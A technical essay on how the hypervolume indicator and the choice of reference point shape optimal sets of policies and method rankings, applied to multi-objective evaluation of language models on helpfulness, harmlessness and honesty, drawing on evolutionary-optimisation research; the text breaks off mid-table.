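Brockhoff (2010), in *Optimal µ-Distributions for the Hypervolume Indicator for Problems With Linear Bi-Objective Fronts*, proved a single formula for the optimal set that covers every straight front and every reference point. For μ policies on this front, the optimal set includes both extremes once both coordinates of the reference point reach 1 + 1/(μ − 1), which is 1.25 for five policies and 1.1 for eleven. Auger and colleagues had earlier given a bound of 2 for any number of policies, which is looser than Brockhoff's unless μ = 2. Ishibuchi and colleagues later extended Brockhoff's threshold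 to more objectives as 1 + 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an even grid.

Brockhoff's formula also covers reference points that are lenient on one objective and strict on the other. With the reference point at a helpfulness loss of 1 and a harm of 1.5, the five best positions are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This set includes the most helpful policy but leaves the safest fifth of the front empty. A harm reference of 1.2 is enough to produce the same set. A lenient harm reference therefore shifts the whole set towards less harmless policies, just as it favoured the less harmless option for a single policy.

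### How many policies go where

For curved fronts, the neighbour condition rarely has a closed-form solution. Auger and colleagues therefore derive the share of policies that falls on each part of the front as μ grows.

The argument starts from the area that the policies fail to cover. Their rectangles form a staircase, and between each pair of neighbours the staircase misses a sliver next to the front. If the gap between the neighbours is Δ, the sliver is nearly a triangle with width Δ and height −f′(x)Δ, so its area is about −½f′(x)Δ². Let δ(x) be the density of policies, meaning that a share δ(x)dx of them lies between x and x + dx. The local gap is then about 1/(μδ(x)), there are about μδ(x)dx such gaps in the stretch, and the total missed area is about

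(1/2μ) ∫ −f′(x)/δ(x) dx.

Maximising hypervolume means making this integral as small as possible while the density still adds up to 1. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers requires −f′(x)/δ(x)² to be the same everywhere, which gives

δ(x) = √(−f′(x)) / ∫ √(−f′(t)) dt.

The density is proportional to the square root of the front's steepness. Substituting this into the formula for the slivers shows that all the missed triangles have equal area.

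One step in the argument lacks a full proof. Auger and colleagues prove that the missed area, multiplied by μ, converges to the integral above without its factor of 1/μ. They then "heuristically deduce" that the limiting density of the optimal sets minimises this integral, since a rigorous proof would need functional analysis beyond the scope of their paper. The 2012 paper still presents the equivalence as a conjecture, though numerical evidence supports it. For the test front y = 1 − x², Auger and colleagues approximated optimal sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 points with a program that repeatedly moved each point to its best position between its neighbours. The resulting histograms quickly approached the predicted density.

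The density on that front is 1.5√x. The quarter of the helpfulness range nearest the most helpful policy therefore contains only an eighth of the policies, because the front is nearly flat there and giving up helpfulness avoids little harm.

As the number of policies grows, their density at any point on the front comes to depend only on how steep the front is there, not on which way it curves or where the point lies. Earlier claims that hypervolume favours the ends of the front, or that it spreads points evenly, therefore don't hold in general, and neither does Zitzler and Thiele's suspicion about fronts with dents. The reference point doesn't appear in the formula for this density. It would hardly affect where most of the policies went if there were thousands of them, but the table above shows how much it matters for five.

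The density δ counts policies per unit of helpfulness. The density per unit of length along the front is proportional to √s/√(1 + s²), where s is the steepness. This is largest at s = 1, so policies are densest where the front slopes at 45 degrees and a unit of helpfulness trades for a unit of harm. A stretch with a steepness of 9 or 1/9 gets 47% as many policies as a 45-degree stretch of the same length. Auger and colleagues take this as support for the view that hypervolume emphasises "knee points", the bends in a front that decision makers often find attractive.

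For reward model scores, however, whether a stretch slopes at 45 degrees depends partly on the units. Multiplying all harmlessness scores and the harmlessness reference by nine turns a stretch with a steepness of 1/9 into a 45-degree stretch. The optimal policies stay the same, but a different part of the plot now looks crowded. Whatever the units, the number of policies on a straight stretch is proportional to √(w × h), where w is the helpfulness lost along the stretch and h is the harmlessness gained. This product is small for a nearly flat or nearly vertical stretch, so maximising hypervolume places few policies there.

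An evaluator can change the density of policies by giving some outcomes more weight than others when measuring the area. In this weighted version, which the 2012 paper analyses, the density is proportional to the square root of the product of steepness and weight. Doubling the density in one region relative to another therefore requires quadrupling its relative weight.

### When an extreme policy drops out

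In the five-policy example, the safest policy was part of the best set only when the reference point was far enough away, because the rectangle that this policy alone covers widens as the reference point moves away. The rectangle's width is r₁ − 1, the helpfulness margin beyond the nadir point. Its height is y′, the harm of the neighbouring policy, since the safest policy has a harm of zero.

Suppose that, at this end of the front, each unit of harm accepted buys q units of helpfulness. Replacing the safest policy with one that has a tiny harm e widens the rectangle by qe and lowers it by e. The gain in area is about q × e × y′ and the loss is about e × (r₁ − 1). The safest policy can stay in the optimal set only if

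r₁ − 1 ≥ q × y′.

On the straight front, q is 1 and the neighbour's harm is 1/(μ − 1), which gives Brockhoff's threshold. Suppose instead that helpfulness initially rises by 5 units per unit of harm and the neighbouring policy has a harm of 0.2. To keep the safest policy in the set, the helpfulness reference then has to be at least 2, a full range beyond the nadir point. With a more typical 10% margin, replacing the safest policy with a slightly more harmful one would raise the set's hypervolume.

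Nobody knows the neighbour's position in advance, so Auger and colleagues derive bounds that hold wherever it is. They consider the hardest case, in which the neighbour sits at the opposite end of the front, and require that moving off the extreme never increases the area. The safest policy is certain to be in the optimal set if r₁ exceeds the largest value of

x + (f(x) − f(x_min))/f′(x)

along the front, and the most helpful policy is certain to be in it if r₂ exceeds the largest value of

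f(x) + f′(x)(x − x_max).

For ZDT1, a standard test problem with the front y = 1 − √x, the first expression simplifies to 3x, so the bound is 3. For DTLZ2, whose front is the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, the bound is about 1.18 at both ends.

| Front | r₁ that guarantees the safest policy | r₂ that guarantees the most helpful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, y = 1 − x | above 2 | above 2 |
| ZDT1, y = 1 − √x | above 3 | no finite value |
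| ZDT2, y = 1 − x² | above 1.5 | above 1.33 |
| DTLZ2, x² + y² = 1 | above 1.18 | above 1.18 |

These values are sufficient but often higher than necessary. On the straight line, five policies need only 1.25. Even so, the values contradict the common advice that any reference point slightly worse than the nadir point is enough to include the extremes.

The value for ZDT1 is missing because no finite reference point can keep the most helpful policy in the optimal set. That policy sits at the left end of the front, where the front is infinitely steep, so giving up a little helpfulness avoids a disproportionate amount of harm. Moving the policy a small amount ε off the extreme loses an area proportional to ε but gains one proportional to √ε. For small enough ε, the gain is larger however far away the reference point is.

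If the two objectives trade places, the same thing happens to the safest policy. The front becomes y = (1 − x)², which is flat at its right end. Accepting a harm of 0.01 there cuts the loss of helpfulness from 1 to 0.9. Hold the neighbouring policy at (0.5, 0.25) and look for the best position of the last one:

| Helpfulness reference r₁ | Best loss of helpfulness | Harm at that position |
|---|---|---|
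| 1.1 | 0.743 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.892 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.0002 |

The safest policy in the set gets closer to the safe end as the reference point moves farther away, but never reaches it. The gap is negligible when the reference point is distant but considerable when it is nearby, at almost 7% of the whole range of harm.

A front of this shape is plausible for a chatbot. The safest policy refuses every request. Answering questions about cooking or grammar adds a lot of helpfulness and hardly any harm, so the front is nearly flat at that end. A slightly less strict policy then always gives a larger hypervolume than one that refuses everything. Most developers would agree with that ranking, but it is less desirable if the last bit of harm matters most, for example when a small share of responses could do serious damage, because hypervolume gives that bit the same weight as any other part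 of the harmlessness scale.

The sets of policies that maximise hypervolume can exclude both extremes of a front. If helpfulness and harmlessness scores trace a quarter circle that bulges towards better scores, the front is vertical at one end and horizontal at the other when plotted as losses. No optimal set then includes the most helpful policy or the safest one. The DTLZ2 front is also a quarter circle, but it curves the other way, so its optimal sets include both extremes.

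If the extremes can be kept at all, a smaller margin is enough to keep them as the number of policies μ grows, because the neighbour moves closer and y′ shrinks. Auger and colleagues proved in 2012 that for any reference point even slightly worse than the nadir point on both objectives, there is a number of policies beyond which every optimal set includes the extremes. On the straight front, a 10% margin is enough with 11 or more policies, and a 1% margin with 101 or more. For other fronts, the theorem shows only that such a number exists, and Auger and colleagues warn that it may be large in practice.

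### Policies that nobody can place freely

The theory identifies the best possible set of policies on a known front. An evaluation of real models compares the policies that training happened to produce, and if two sets of these both fall short of the best possible set, the theory doesn't determine which has the larger hypervolume.

A set of policies that includes both extremes can score lower than one that includes neither, even when the reference point guarantees the extremes a place in the optimal set. On the straight front with the reference point at (1.25, 1.25), the best set of five policies includes both extremes. Suppose one method produces policies at 0, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 1, and another produces policies at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The first method's set has both extremes, but its other three policies are close together, and it scores 0.858 against the second's 0.923. It doesn't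 match the second until the reference point is at about (1.58, 1.58).

Developers also control training weights more directly than positions on the front. On the straight front, exactly maximising a weighted sum leads to one of the two extremes if the weights are unequal, while every policy on the front ties if they are equal. A sweep of eleven weights would therefore not produce the evenly spaced set that maximises hypervolume. Real training is less exact and real fronts are seldom straight, but there is no general reason to expect a uniform sweep of weights to produce the spacing that maximises hypervolume.

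The theory is more useful for comparing sets of different sizes. Auger and colleagues proved that the maximum hypervolume of μ + 1 policies is strictly larger than that of μ policies, if the front has enough points that beat the reference point. With the reference point at the nadir point of the straight front, the maximum is μ/(2(μ + 1)), or 0.417 for five policies and 0.458 for eleven. A method evaluated at eleven settings can therefore score 10% higher than one evaluated at five, even if both reach the same front and their policies are optimally spaced.

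Brockhoff suggests comparing algorithms on test problems against the exact maximum. In the example above, the maximum for five policies is 0.938, so the first method achieves 91% of it and the second 98%. This comparison requires knowing the front, so it can't be used for language models.

### Coverage of the front

A set with the largest hypervolume might still leave some preferences badly served. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen, 2018) tested this with the approximation ratio, which doesn't use a reference point. For positive scores where higher is better, the ratio is the smallest factor by which all the policies' scores must be multiplied so that, for every outcome on the front, some policy matches it on both objectives. A ratio of 1 would mean perfect coverage.

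For straight fronts, and for fronts of the form y = c/x, they proved that hypervolume and the approximation ratio pick the same set if both have to include the two extremes. Without that requirement, the match depends on the reference point. Their example is the straight front from (1, 2) to (2, 1) with ten policies, where the best possible ratio is 31/30:

| Reference point | Approximation ratio of the set with the largest hypervolume |
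|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 4/3, about 1.333 |
| (1, 1), the nadir point | 22/21, about 1.048 |
| (30/31, 30/31) | 31/30, about 1.033 |
| (8/9, 8/9) or lower | 27/26, about 1.038 |

The best reference point is only about 3% of the front's range below the nadir point. With the reference point at the nadir point, the set covers the ends of the front poorly. At or below (8/9, 8/9), Brockhoff's threshold for ten policies, the set includes the two extremes, which leaves slightly wider gaps between the other policies. On this front, a distant reference point does less damage than one that is too close.

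On other shapes the two criteria disagree even when both sets include the extremes. For twelve policies on a quarter circle that bulges towards better scores, the set with the largest hypervolume has a ratio of 1.025, and the best possible ratio is 1.021. When Friedrich and colleagues stretched one axis 200-fold, these ratios became 1.038 and 1.030. The policies in the set with the largest hypervolume kept their relative positions under the stretch, but those in the set with the best ratio did not, so the two sets could not match at every scale. For three policies on some stretched fronts with a dent, the disagreement seemed to grow without limit.

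They also cite a more reassuring proof by Bringmann and Friedrich. As the set size μ increases, the worst ratio of hypervolume-optimal sets across all possible fronts approaches the best worst-case ratio that any sets of that size can achieve.

These results apply to scores with a meaningful zero, such as the share of requests that a model answers correctly. They are of little use for reward model scores, whose zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score and to the reference point in the example above leaves the same ten policies with the largest hypervolume, but the ratio at the nadir point falls from 22/21 to 132/131. The lower ratio makes the coverage seem almost perfect, although the policies are the same.

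### Three objectives

Evaluations often add a third objective, such as honesty. Much of the two-objective theory then fails, including its simple chain of conditions, because a policy no longer has just two neighbours. Auger, Bader and Brockhoff showed in *Theoretically Investigating Optimal µ-Distributions for the Hypervolume Indicator* (2010) that the region covered by only one policy is a box with step-shaped pieces cut out along all three axes. Any number of other policies can affect its shape.

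Some two-objective results carry over to three objectives. An optimal set still exists if the front is continuous, and allowing more policies still strictly increases the maximum hypervolume. As with two objectives, no finite reference point can bring the policy with the largest loss on one objective into an optimal set if slightly reducing that loss barely increases the other two losses.

With three objectives, even spacing no longer always maximises hypervolume, even on a flat front. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) compares even grids of 3 to 66 points on triangular fronts with the best sets that an evolutionary algorithm found in 100 long runs. The algorithm never beat the grids of 3 and 6 points. From 10 points upwards, it always found an uneven set with a larger hypervolume, though by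 less than 0.5% each time. The paper also proves that replacing any single point of an even grid cannot increase its hypervolume, so a method that updates its collection of policies one at a time could get stuck there. The paper does not determine the exact optimal sets for these fronts.

With three objectives, the reference point can have a stronger effect than it does on a straight front with two, where nothing changes beyond 1 + 1/(μ − 1). On the triangular front, the three losses each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 2. None of the policies in the optimal set lies on the sides of this triangle when the reference point is at the nadir point, but all of them do when it is very distant, at 101 on each axis. Every policy on a side has the worst possible score on helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, so an evaluator who chose a distant reference point to be cautious would favour a set made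 up entirely of such policies. The inverted triangle, where the losses add up to 1, does not have this problem, because the optimal set stops changing once the reference point reaches 1 + 1/H.

A third objective also has an effect when it only repeats one of the others. Shang and colleagues consider a case where two objectives always agree and the third conflicts with both. If the first two are different measures of helpfulness and the third is harmlessness, the losses might be (1, 1, 0) for the safest policy, (0, 0, 1) for the most helpful one and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for a compromise. With the reference point at 1.5 on each axis, the compromise contributes a volume of 0.375. Moving it to (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) raises its contribution to 0.384, and the best position is at a harm of about 0.58. With only one measure of helpfulness, the best position would be in the middle. Scoring helpfulness twice therefore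 moves the best compromise towards more harm, even though the reference point is the same distance away on every axis.

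## Experiments that vary the reference point

Researchers in evolutionary optimisation have tested how much the reference point matters by moving it while keeping the solutions fixed. The field has no standard reference point. For the test problem DTLZ1, Ishibuchi and colleagues found published studies that used the nadir point and others that set the reference point 1%, 10%, 40% or 100% beyond it.

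These experiments again use losses, so lower is better, and scale each loss to run from 0 to 1 on the front. The reference point has the same value r on every axis. It is the nadir point when r = 1 and lies 10% beyond the nadir on each axis when r = 1.1.

### Seven sets under eleven reference points

In 2018, Ishibuchi and colleagues built seven sets of 91 points on each of four fronts with three objectives. Every point lay on the true front, so the sets differed only in how they covered it. One was an even grid. Three leaned towards the centre to different degrees, and three leaned towards the sides. The researchers then checked which set had the largest hypervolume at eleven reference points:

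| Front | r = 1.01 to 1.04 | r = 1.06 to 1.1 | r = 1.2 and 1.4 | r = 1.6 to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 (flat) | even | even | even | even |
| DTLZ2 (curved) | even | even | even | even |
| Minus-DTLZ1 (flat, inverted) | slightly central | even | slightly towards the sides | more towards the sides |
| Minus-DTLZ2 (curved, inverted) | more central | more central | slightly central | even |

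The reference point did not change the winner on the first two fronts. On Minus-DTLZ1, the winner changed three times, and the even grid won at only three of the eleven reference points. Two studies, one using a margin of 4% and the other 20%, would have found different winners, neither of them the even grid.

Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2017), in *Reference Point Specification in Hypervolume Calculation for Fair Comparison and Efficient Search*, had run a finer version of this test. They made 21 sets by varying the spacing of the even 91-point grid in steps, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original. On the inverted flat front, the best spacing was 0.8 times the original at r = 1.01 and 1.35 times at r = 1.5. On the front of DTLZ1, the original spacing was best at every reference point they tried.

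### Triangular and inverted triangular fronts

The difference comes from the shape of the front. On DTLZ1 the three losses add up to 1, and the front is a triangle with corners such as (1, 0, 0). A policy at this corner gives up one objective completely and is the best available on the other two. On Minus-DTLZ1 the losses add up to 2, and the corners are points such as (0, 1, 1), the best on one objective and the worst on both others. Ishibuchi and colleagues call the first shape triangular and the second inverted triangular. (The names swap if the axes show scores instead of losses, so the triangular front in Shang and colleagues' work on even grids is the inverted one here.)

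Suppose the three losses are in helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and an evaluator moves the reference point outwards on helpfulness alone. Each set gains the slab described earlier, whose base is its hypervolume on harmlessness and honesty. On the triangular front, the policy at (1, 0, 0) is at least as good as every other policy on those two objectives. It alone determines the base, so every set that includes it gains the same slab.

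On the inverted front, no policy is best on both harmlessness and honesty. The policies with the worst helpfulness, a loss of 1, form one side of the triangle, along which harmlessness trades off against honesty. Each of these policies adds area to the base of the slab, so each contributes more hypervolume as the reference point moves away. A distant reference point therefore favors sets whose policies are concentrated along the sides of the triangle.

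With more objectives the difference grows quickly. Ishibuchi and colleagues spread 1,001 points evenly over each kind of front with five objectives and computed every point's hypervolume contribution. In units of one hundred-thousandth:

| r | Extreme point, triangular front | Extreme point, inverted front | Point inside either front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1 |
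| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 625 | 1 |

These numbers follow from the shape of the box that each point alone covers on a grid with a spacing of 0.1. An extreme point on the inverted front has the worst value on four of the five objectives, so four edges of its box have length r − 1 and the fifth has length 0.1, which gives a volume of 0.1 × (r − 1)⁴. An extreme point on the triangular front has the worst value on only one objective, so its box has a volume of 0.1⁴ × (r − 1). Moving r from 1.1 to 1.5 multiplies r − 1 by 5, so the first volume grows by a factor of 5⁴ = 625 and the second by a factor of 5.

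Other points on the boundary of the inverted front also gain, though less. At r = 1.5, the 126 points inside that front make up an eighth of the set but only 0.5% of the summed contributions. Finding good all-round compromises then hardly affects a method's score.

*Large Language Model-Based Benchmarking Experiment Settings for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports the same split between the two shapes with three and five objectives.

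The fronts of practical problems can be triangular, inverted triangular, or a mixture. In 2018, Ishibuchi and colleagues approximated the front of a three-objective knapsack problem with 31,509 solutions and found that it was an inverted triangle. They then used a program to pick 50 solutions that maximized hypervolume. It picked only a few solutions near the sides of the triangle at r = 1.01, but many at r = 2.0. The front of a car side-impact design problem was triangular in one half and inverted in the other.

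A chatbot scored on helpfulness, harmlessness and cost would probably also have a mixed front. A policy that refuses every request in one short sentence is both the safest and the cheapest, so it forms a corner of the triangular kind. The most helpful policy may well be the most harmful and the most expensive, which would make it a corner of the inverted kind. Moving the reference point on helpfulness would then raise the contribution of the refusing policy alone, while moving it on harmlessness would raise the contribution of every policy along the trade-off between helpfulness and cost. Replacing cost with honesty could have much the same effect, because a model that always refuses also makes no false claims.

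### The rule r = 1 + 1/H

Ishibuchi and colleagues wanted a reference point under which a set spread evenly over a flat front has a large hypervolume and each of its members contributes about the same amount.

For five policies on the straight two-objective front, each middle policy contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and each extreme policy contributes 0.25 × (r − 1). The two are equal at r = 1.25, which is also Brockhoff's threshold. In general, an even grid with H steps along each side has a spacing of 1/H, and the contributions are equal when the margin beyond the nadir point matches that spacing:

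r = 1 + 1/H.

For μ policies and m objectives, H is the largest whole number for which the even grid's point count, C(H + m − 1, m − 1), is at most μ. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The 91 points on three objectives give H = 12 and r = 1.083, which is within the narrow range where the even grid won on Minus-DTLZ1.

The margin has to grow when an evaluation adds objectives without adding policies. For a sweep of eleven settings, as in Lee and colleagues' study, the rule gives r = 1.1 with two objectives (H = 10), 1.33 with three (H = 3) and 1.5 with four (H = 2). The usual 10% margin is large enough to compare eleven policies on helpfulness and harmlessness, but too small if honesty is added as a third objective.

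The rule fails on Minus-DTLZ2. At r = 1.083, a set heavily concentrated towards the centre scores highest, and the even grid wins only when r is 1.6 or more. This front bulges towards better scores, and policies near its edges add little area, as they do on the quarter circle that bulges the same way. Ishibuchi and colleagues leave a version of the rule for curved fronts to future research.

Even coverage of the front is also a preference that not everyone shares. Ishibuchi and colleagues (2017) advise a larger r for anyone with a clear reason to value the two extremes more than the other solutions. A company that will ship one balanced assistant has reason to value the extremes less. The rule also assumes that the evaluator knows the best and worst values on the front, but nobody knows these for language models.

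### Searches that narrow or drift

A reference point can cause more problems when hypervolume guides the search, because it then affects which solutions the search produces. Ishibuchi and colleagues tested this with SMS-EMOA, a program that keeps a population of fixed size by creating one new solution at a time and discarding whichever solution contributes the least hypervolume. They ran it five times for each setting, with 100,000 generations per run and populations of 15 and 50.

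At r = 1.01, the final population always converged to a small region of the front on both DTLZ1 and Minus-DTLZ1. With r set by the rule, the solutions spread well over both fronts. At r = 2.0, the results on DTLZ1 were still good, but on Minus-DTLZ1 many solutions ended up on the sides of the front.

The collapse at 1.01 probably has to do with how the program set its scale. The true front wasn't available to the program, so in every generation it estimated the best and worst values from its current population. With a margin of 1%, the outermost solutions contribute almost nothing to the hypervolume, and the program tends to discard them. The worst values in the population then move inwards, the reference point follows, and the next outermost solutions risk being discarded too. In a separate test on DTLZ1, where the reference point stayed fixed at the true nadir point, the best set of 50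 solutions lacked the three corners but otherwise covered the front well.

A training program that rewards a language model for added hypervolume could lose its most helpful and most harmless checkpoints in the same way if it kept resetting the reference point to just below the worst scores of the current checkpoints.

When an experiment tests a search program, the reference point can also affect the result by changing the program's other settings. *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) compares two reference points on the same two-objective problems. The program normally derives the width of its first search step from the reference point, so the researchers fixed that width by hand to separate the effect of the reference point from the effect of the step.

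Greedy selection is a simpler procedure that is similarly sensitive to the reference point. It starts with the single best solution and repeatedly adds the one that increases the hypervolume most. *Reference Point Specification in Greedy Inclusion Hypervolume-based Subset Selection* (2025) studies how the reference point affects the spacing of the selected solutions on two-objective fronts that are straight, convex, concave or disconnected, with up to 210 points.

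A five-solution example on the straight front shows why greedy selection needs its own analysis. The first choice is always the middle, at a helpfulness loss of 0.5. The next solution to the right adds an area of (r − x)(x − 0.5), which is largest at x = (r + 0.5)/2, or at the end of the front if that value exceeds 1. With r = 1.25, the program picks 0.875 and, on the other side, 0.125. It then fills the gaps with 0.3125 and 0.6875. These five solutions are evenly spaced but leave out both ends of the front, and their hypervolume is 0.914. The best five positions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, reach 0.938. The greedy program finds those positions only when r is at least 1.5, which puts the reference point twice as far beyond the end of the front as Brockhoff's threshold requires.

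### Comparisons of algorithms

Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2022), in *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, moved the reference point over a much wider range. They compared four sets of 66 points on the inverted flat front with three objectives, raising r from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.01:

| Reference point r | Set with the largest hypervolume |
|---|---|
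| 1 to 1.05 | only points inside the front |
| 1.06 to 1.29 | even grid |
| 1.30 to 6.08 | 15 points inside, 51 on the sides |
| 6.09 to 10 | only points on the sides |

Each of the four sets had the largest hypervolume at some reference point. When the front was inverted to make it triangular, the even grid had the largest hypervolume at every reference point.

They argue that this sensitivity has received too little attention because nearly all the problems in the two most popular test collections have triangular fronts. Certain algorithms also do better on those collections than on other problems. With the reference point fixed at 1.1, MOEA/DD had the largest average hypervolume on 12 of 16 DTLZ problems but on none of the 16 inverted versions. The reference point didn't cause that reversal, but a comparison on triangular fronts alone would have missed both the reversal and the sensitivity.

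Ishibuchi and colleagues recommend computing hypervolume from more than one reference point, for example 1.2 and 2.0. If the results agree, they "seem to be reliable", and if not, researchers should add a different measure. This check detects the disagreement among the four sets above, since the even grid wins at 1.2 and the set with 51 points on the sides wins at 2.0. But the same set wins at 2.0 and 5.0, so a researcher who used only those two reference points would have missed the three other winners.

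### A robustness check in reinforcement learning

Few studies of trained policies report such a check, but *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) does. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, which becomes hard when there are many separate rewards. Park and Sung compress the rewards into a few combined ones during training, then score the resulting policies on all the original rewards. They compare their method with the same algorithm without compression and with three other ways of compressing: principal component analysis (PCA), a version of PCA without negative weights (NPCA), and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns its own compression.

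Their larger task is a simulated crossroads with sixteen objectives, one for the waiting time in each inbound lane. They first measured hypervolume from −10,000 on every objective, then from −20,000 and −40,000. Waiting times cannot be negative, so the best conceivable score is zero on every lane. Dividing each reported hypervolume by that of a policy with no waiting at all gives comparable percentages:

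| Method | From −10,000 | From −20,000 | From −40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Sung | 16.7% | 45% | 68% |
| NPCA | 1.9% | 18% | 44% |
| No compression | 0.4% | 8% | 37% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0007% | 0.5% | 5% |
| PCA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five methods rank in the same order in every column, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the reference point. Park and Sung's method has 8.6 times the hypervolume of the runner-up at the nearest reference point, 2.5 times at the next and 1.5 times at the farthest. Small differences compound over sixteen objectives. Between two single policies, a ratio of 8.6 would correspond to a margin about 14% larger in every lane, and a ratio of 1.5 to a margin about 3% larger.

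The stable order of the other methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of their scores are very close. Park and Sung drop the best and worst of eight runs and average the other six. At the farthest reference point, NPCA scores 1.9 ± 0.4 and the method without compression 1.6 ± 0.8, in units of 10⁷³, so their ranges overlap. In the second task, a simulated moon landing with five objectives, PCA places second with 3.2 and the uncompressed method third with 3.1, but both have a spread above 4. When the reference point moves from −100 to −150 on four of the five objectives, the order again stays the same, but the ratio of the winner's score to PCA's falls from 8 to about 4.

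A score of zero shows that no policy beat the reference point on every objective, but not by how much the policies missed. In the traffic task, one lane with very long waits is enough to exclude a policy, however well it does on the other fifteen. Park and Sung report that most solutions in this task fell inside the region they had chosen, except those from PCA, which scored zero. In the landing task, the autoencoder scored zero from both reference points. The reference value for a successful landing stayed at 0 both times, so if the autoencoder's policies mostly crashed, relaxing the other four values could not have helped.

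Zeros can also hide differences between methods. Ishibuchi and colleagues ran three versions of one algorithm on a hard problem with ten objectives and measured hypervolume from a reference point of 1.2. All three averaged zero up to generation 1,000. By generation 5,000, one was clearly ahead and the other two were still at zero. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* warns that when methods differ greatly in quality, sometimes only the best one scores above zero. To avoid this, its experiments use a reference point slightly worse than the nadir point of the best randomly generated solutions.

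Park and Sung also computed expected utility, which uses no reference point. It is the average weighted score that a set of policies delivers over a range of preference weights. Their method still comes first in both tasks, but in the traffic task the uncompressed method (−3,400) overtakes NPCA (−4,400) for second place. Park and Sung point out that the uncompressed method trains on evenly spaced weights over the original objectives, which helps it on this measure.

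Their check supports the claim that their method is the best of the five, but it covers only a limited set of reference points. All of the new points are farther away than the original, and in the traffic task they are farther by the same amount on every objective. An evaluator who is lenient on one objective and strict on another could still get a different order. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) similarly cautions that, although its own ranking held as the reference point moved outwards, this stability "should not be interpreted as reference-point invariance".

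### Two objectives and three

The experiments on inverted triangles overstate the problem when helpfulness and harmlessness are the only objectives, because with two objectives the reference point affects only the contributions of the two extreme policies. On the straight front with five even policies, losing an extreme policy reduces hypervolume 40% as much as losing a middle one when r is 1.1, equally when r is 1.25, and twice as much when r is 1.5. Ishibuchi and colleagues describe the effect on such a front as not large. This is true for the best set, but by the gap formula, changing r can still reverse the ranking of two families that fall short of that set if their extreme policies differ.

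Once there is a third objective, moving the reference point can change how families rank even if they have the same best scores. One example uses two families of six policies on the inverted flat front, both of which include the three corners. The even family adds the midpoints of the sides, such as (1, 0.5, 0.5), and the inner family adds (0.5, 0.75, 0.75) and the other two orderings of those scores.

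| r | Even family | Inner family |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.106 | **0.150** |
| 1.5 | **1.250** | 1.219 |
| 2.0 | **4.750** | 4.625 |

Both families have a best loss of 0 on every objective, yet their order by hypervolume reverses at r = 1.33. The even family has the larger hypervolume at r = 1.5, the value given by the rule for six policies. The inner family has the larger hypervolume at the common 10% margin (r = 1.1).

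Checking two reference points is also less informative with three objectives. With two objectives, the gap between families changes linearly, so if the same family leads at two reference points, it leads everywhere on the straight line between them. With three objectives, the gap along the diagonal is a quadratic function of r, so it can change sign twice. If the best losses of the even family are 0.02 instead of 0, the inner family leads at r = 1.1 and r = 5, but the even family leads at r = 2.

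An evaluator can check more thoroughly by choosing a lowest and a highest plausible value for each coordinate of the reference point and computing the hypervolumes at every combination of these values. If one family leads at all the combinations, it leads at every reference point in between, provided that no policy ever falls outside the reference region. This holds for any number of objectives because the gap is linear in each coordinate separately. In the example, the even family leads at (5, 1.1, 1.1), a reversal that does not appear when all coordinates are 1.1 or all are 5. The check takes four combinations for helpfulness and harmlessness and eight with a third objective, but it would take 65,536 for Park and Sung's sixteen objectives.

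## Reference points in published alignment studies

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how alignment researchers choose a reference point. They are only a sample, so they can't show how common each practice is.

Lee and colleagues set the reference point slightly below the lowest scores among all the methods they compare. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest observed scores without a margin. Its two objectives, "user welfare" and "LLM welfare", are each a weighted sum of answer quality, length and other features of a response. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026), which adapts small models to individual users from 20 examples each, rescales every score to run from 0 to 1 and uses zero as the reference point. *APEX*, the study of image generation mentioned earlier, uses the scores of the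 model before fine-tuning. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) compares harnesses, the code around a language model that builds its prompts and reads its answers.

| Study | Objectives | Reference point | Depends on the methods compared? | Another tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Harmlessness and helpfulness; humour and helpfulness; summary quality and faithfulness | Lowest observed scores, minus 10% of the range | Yes | No |
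| Zhu and colleagues | User welfare and LLM welfare | Lowest observed scores | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Helpfulness and safety; helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness | Zero, after min–max scaling | Yes, if their scores set the minimum | No |
| *APEX* | Text accuracy, human preference, image quality and aesthetics | Base model's scores, or scores early in training | Not when it is the base model | Two points, but on different data |
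| Mukherjee and Tanjim | Accuracy, safety and token use | Not given with the headline result | – | – |

### The lowest observed score with a 10% margin

Lee and colleagues trained every method on Meta's open model LLaMA-2-7B and repeated the comparison with five random seeds. To set the reference point for each objective, they took the lowest average score that any method obtained at any of the eleven preference weights and subtracted a tenth of the range of scores. They say the subtraction is for numerical stability.

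They also report each method's average weighted score over the eleven settings, its weighted score at the setting it serves worst, and the spread between its worst and best settings. Adding the spread to the worst score gives the best one. These are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts:

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Worst setting | Best setting |
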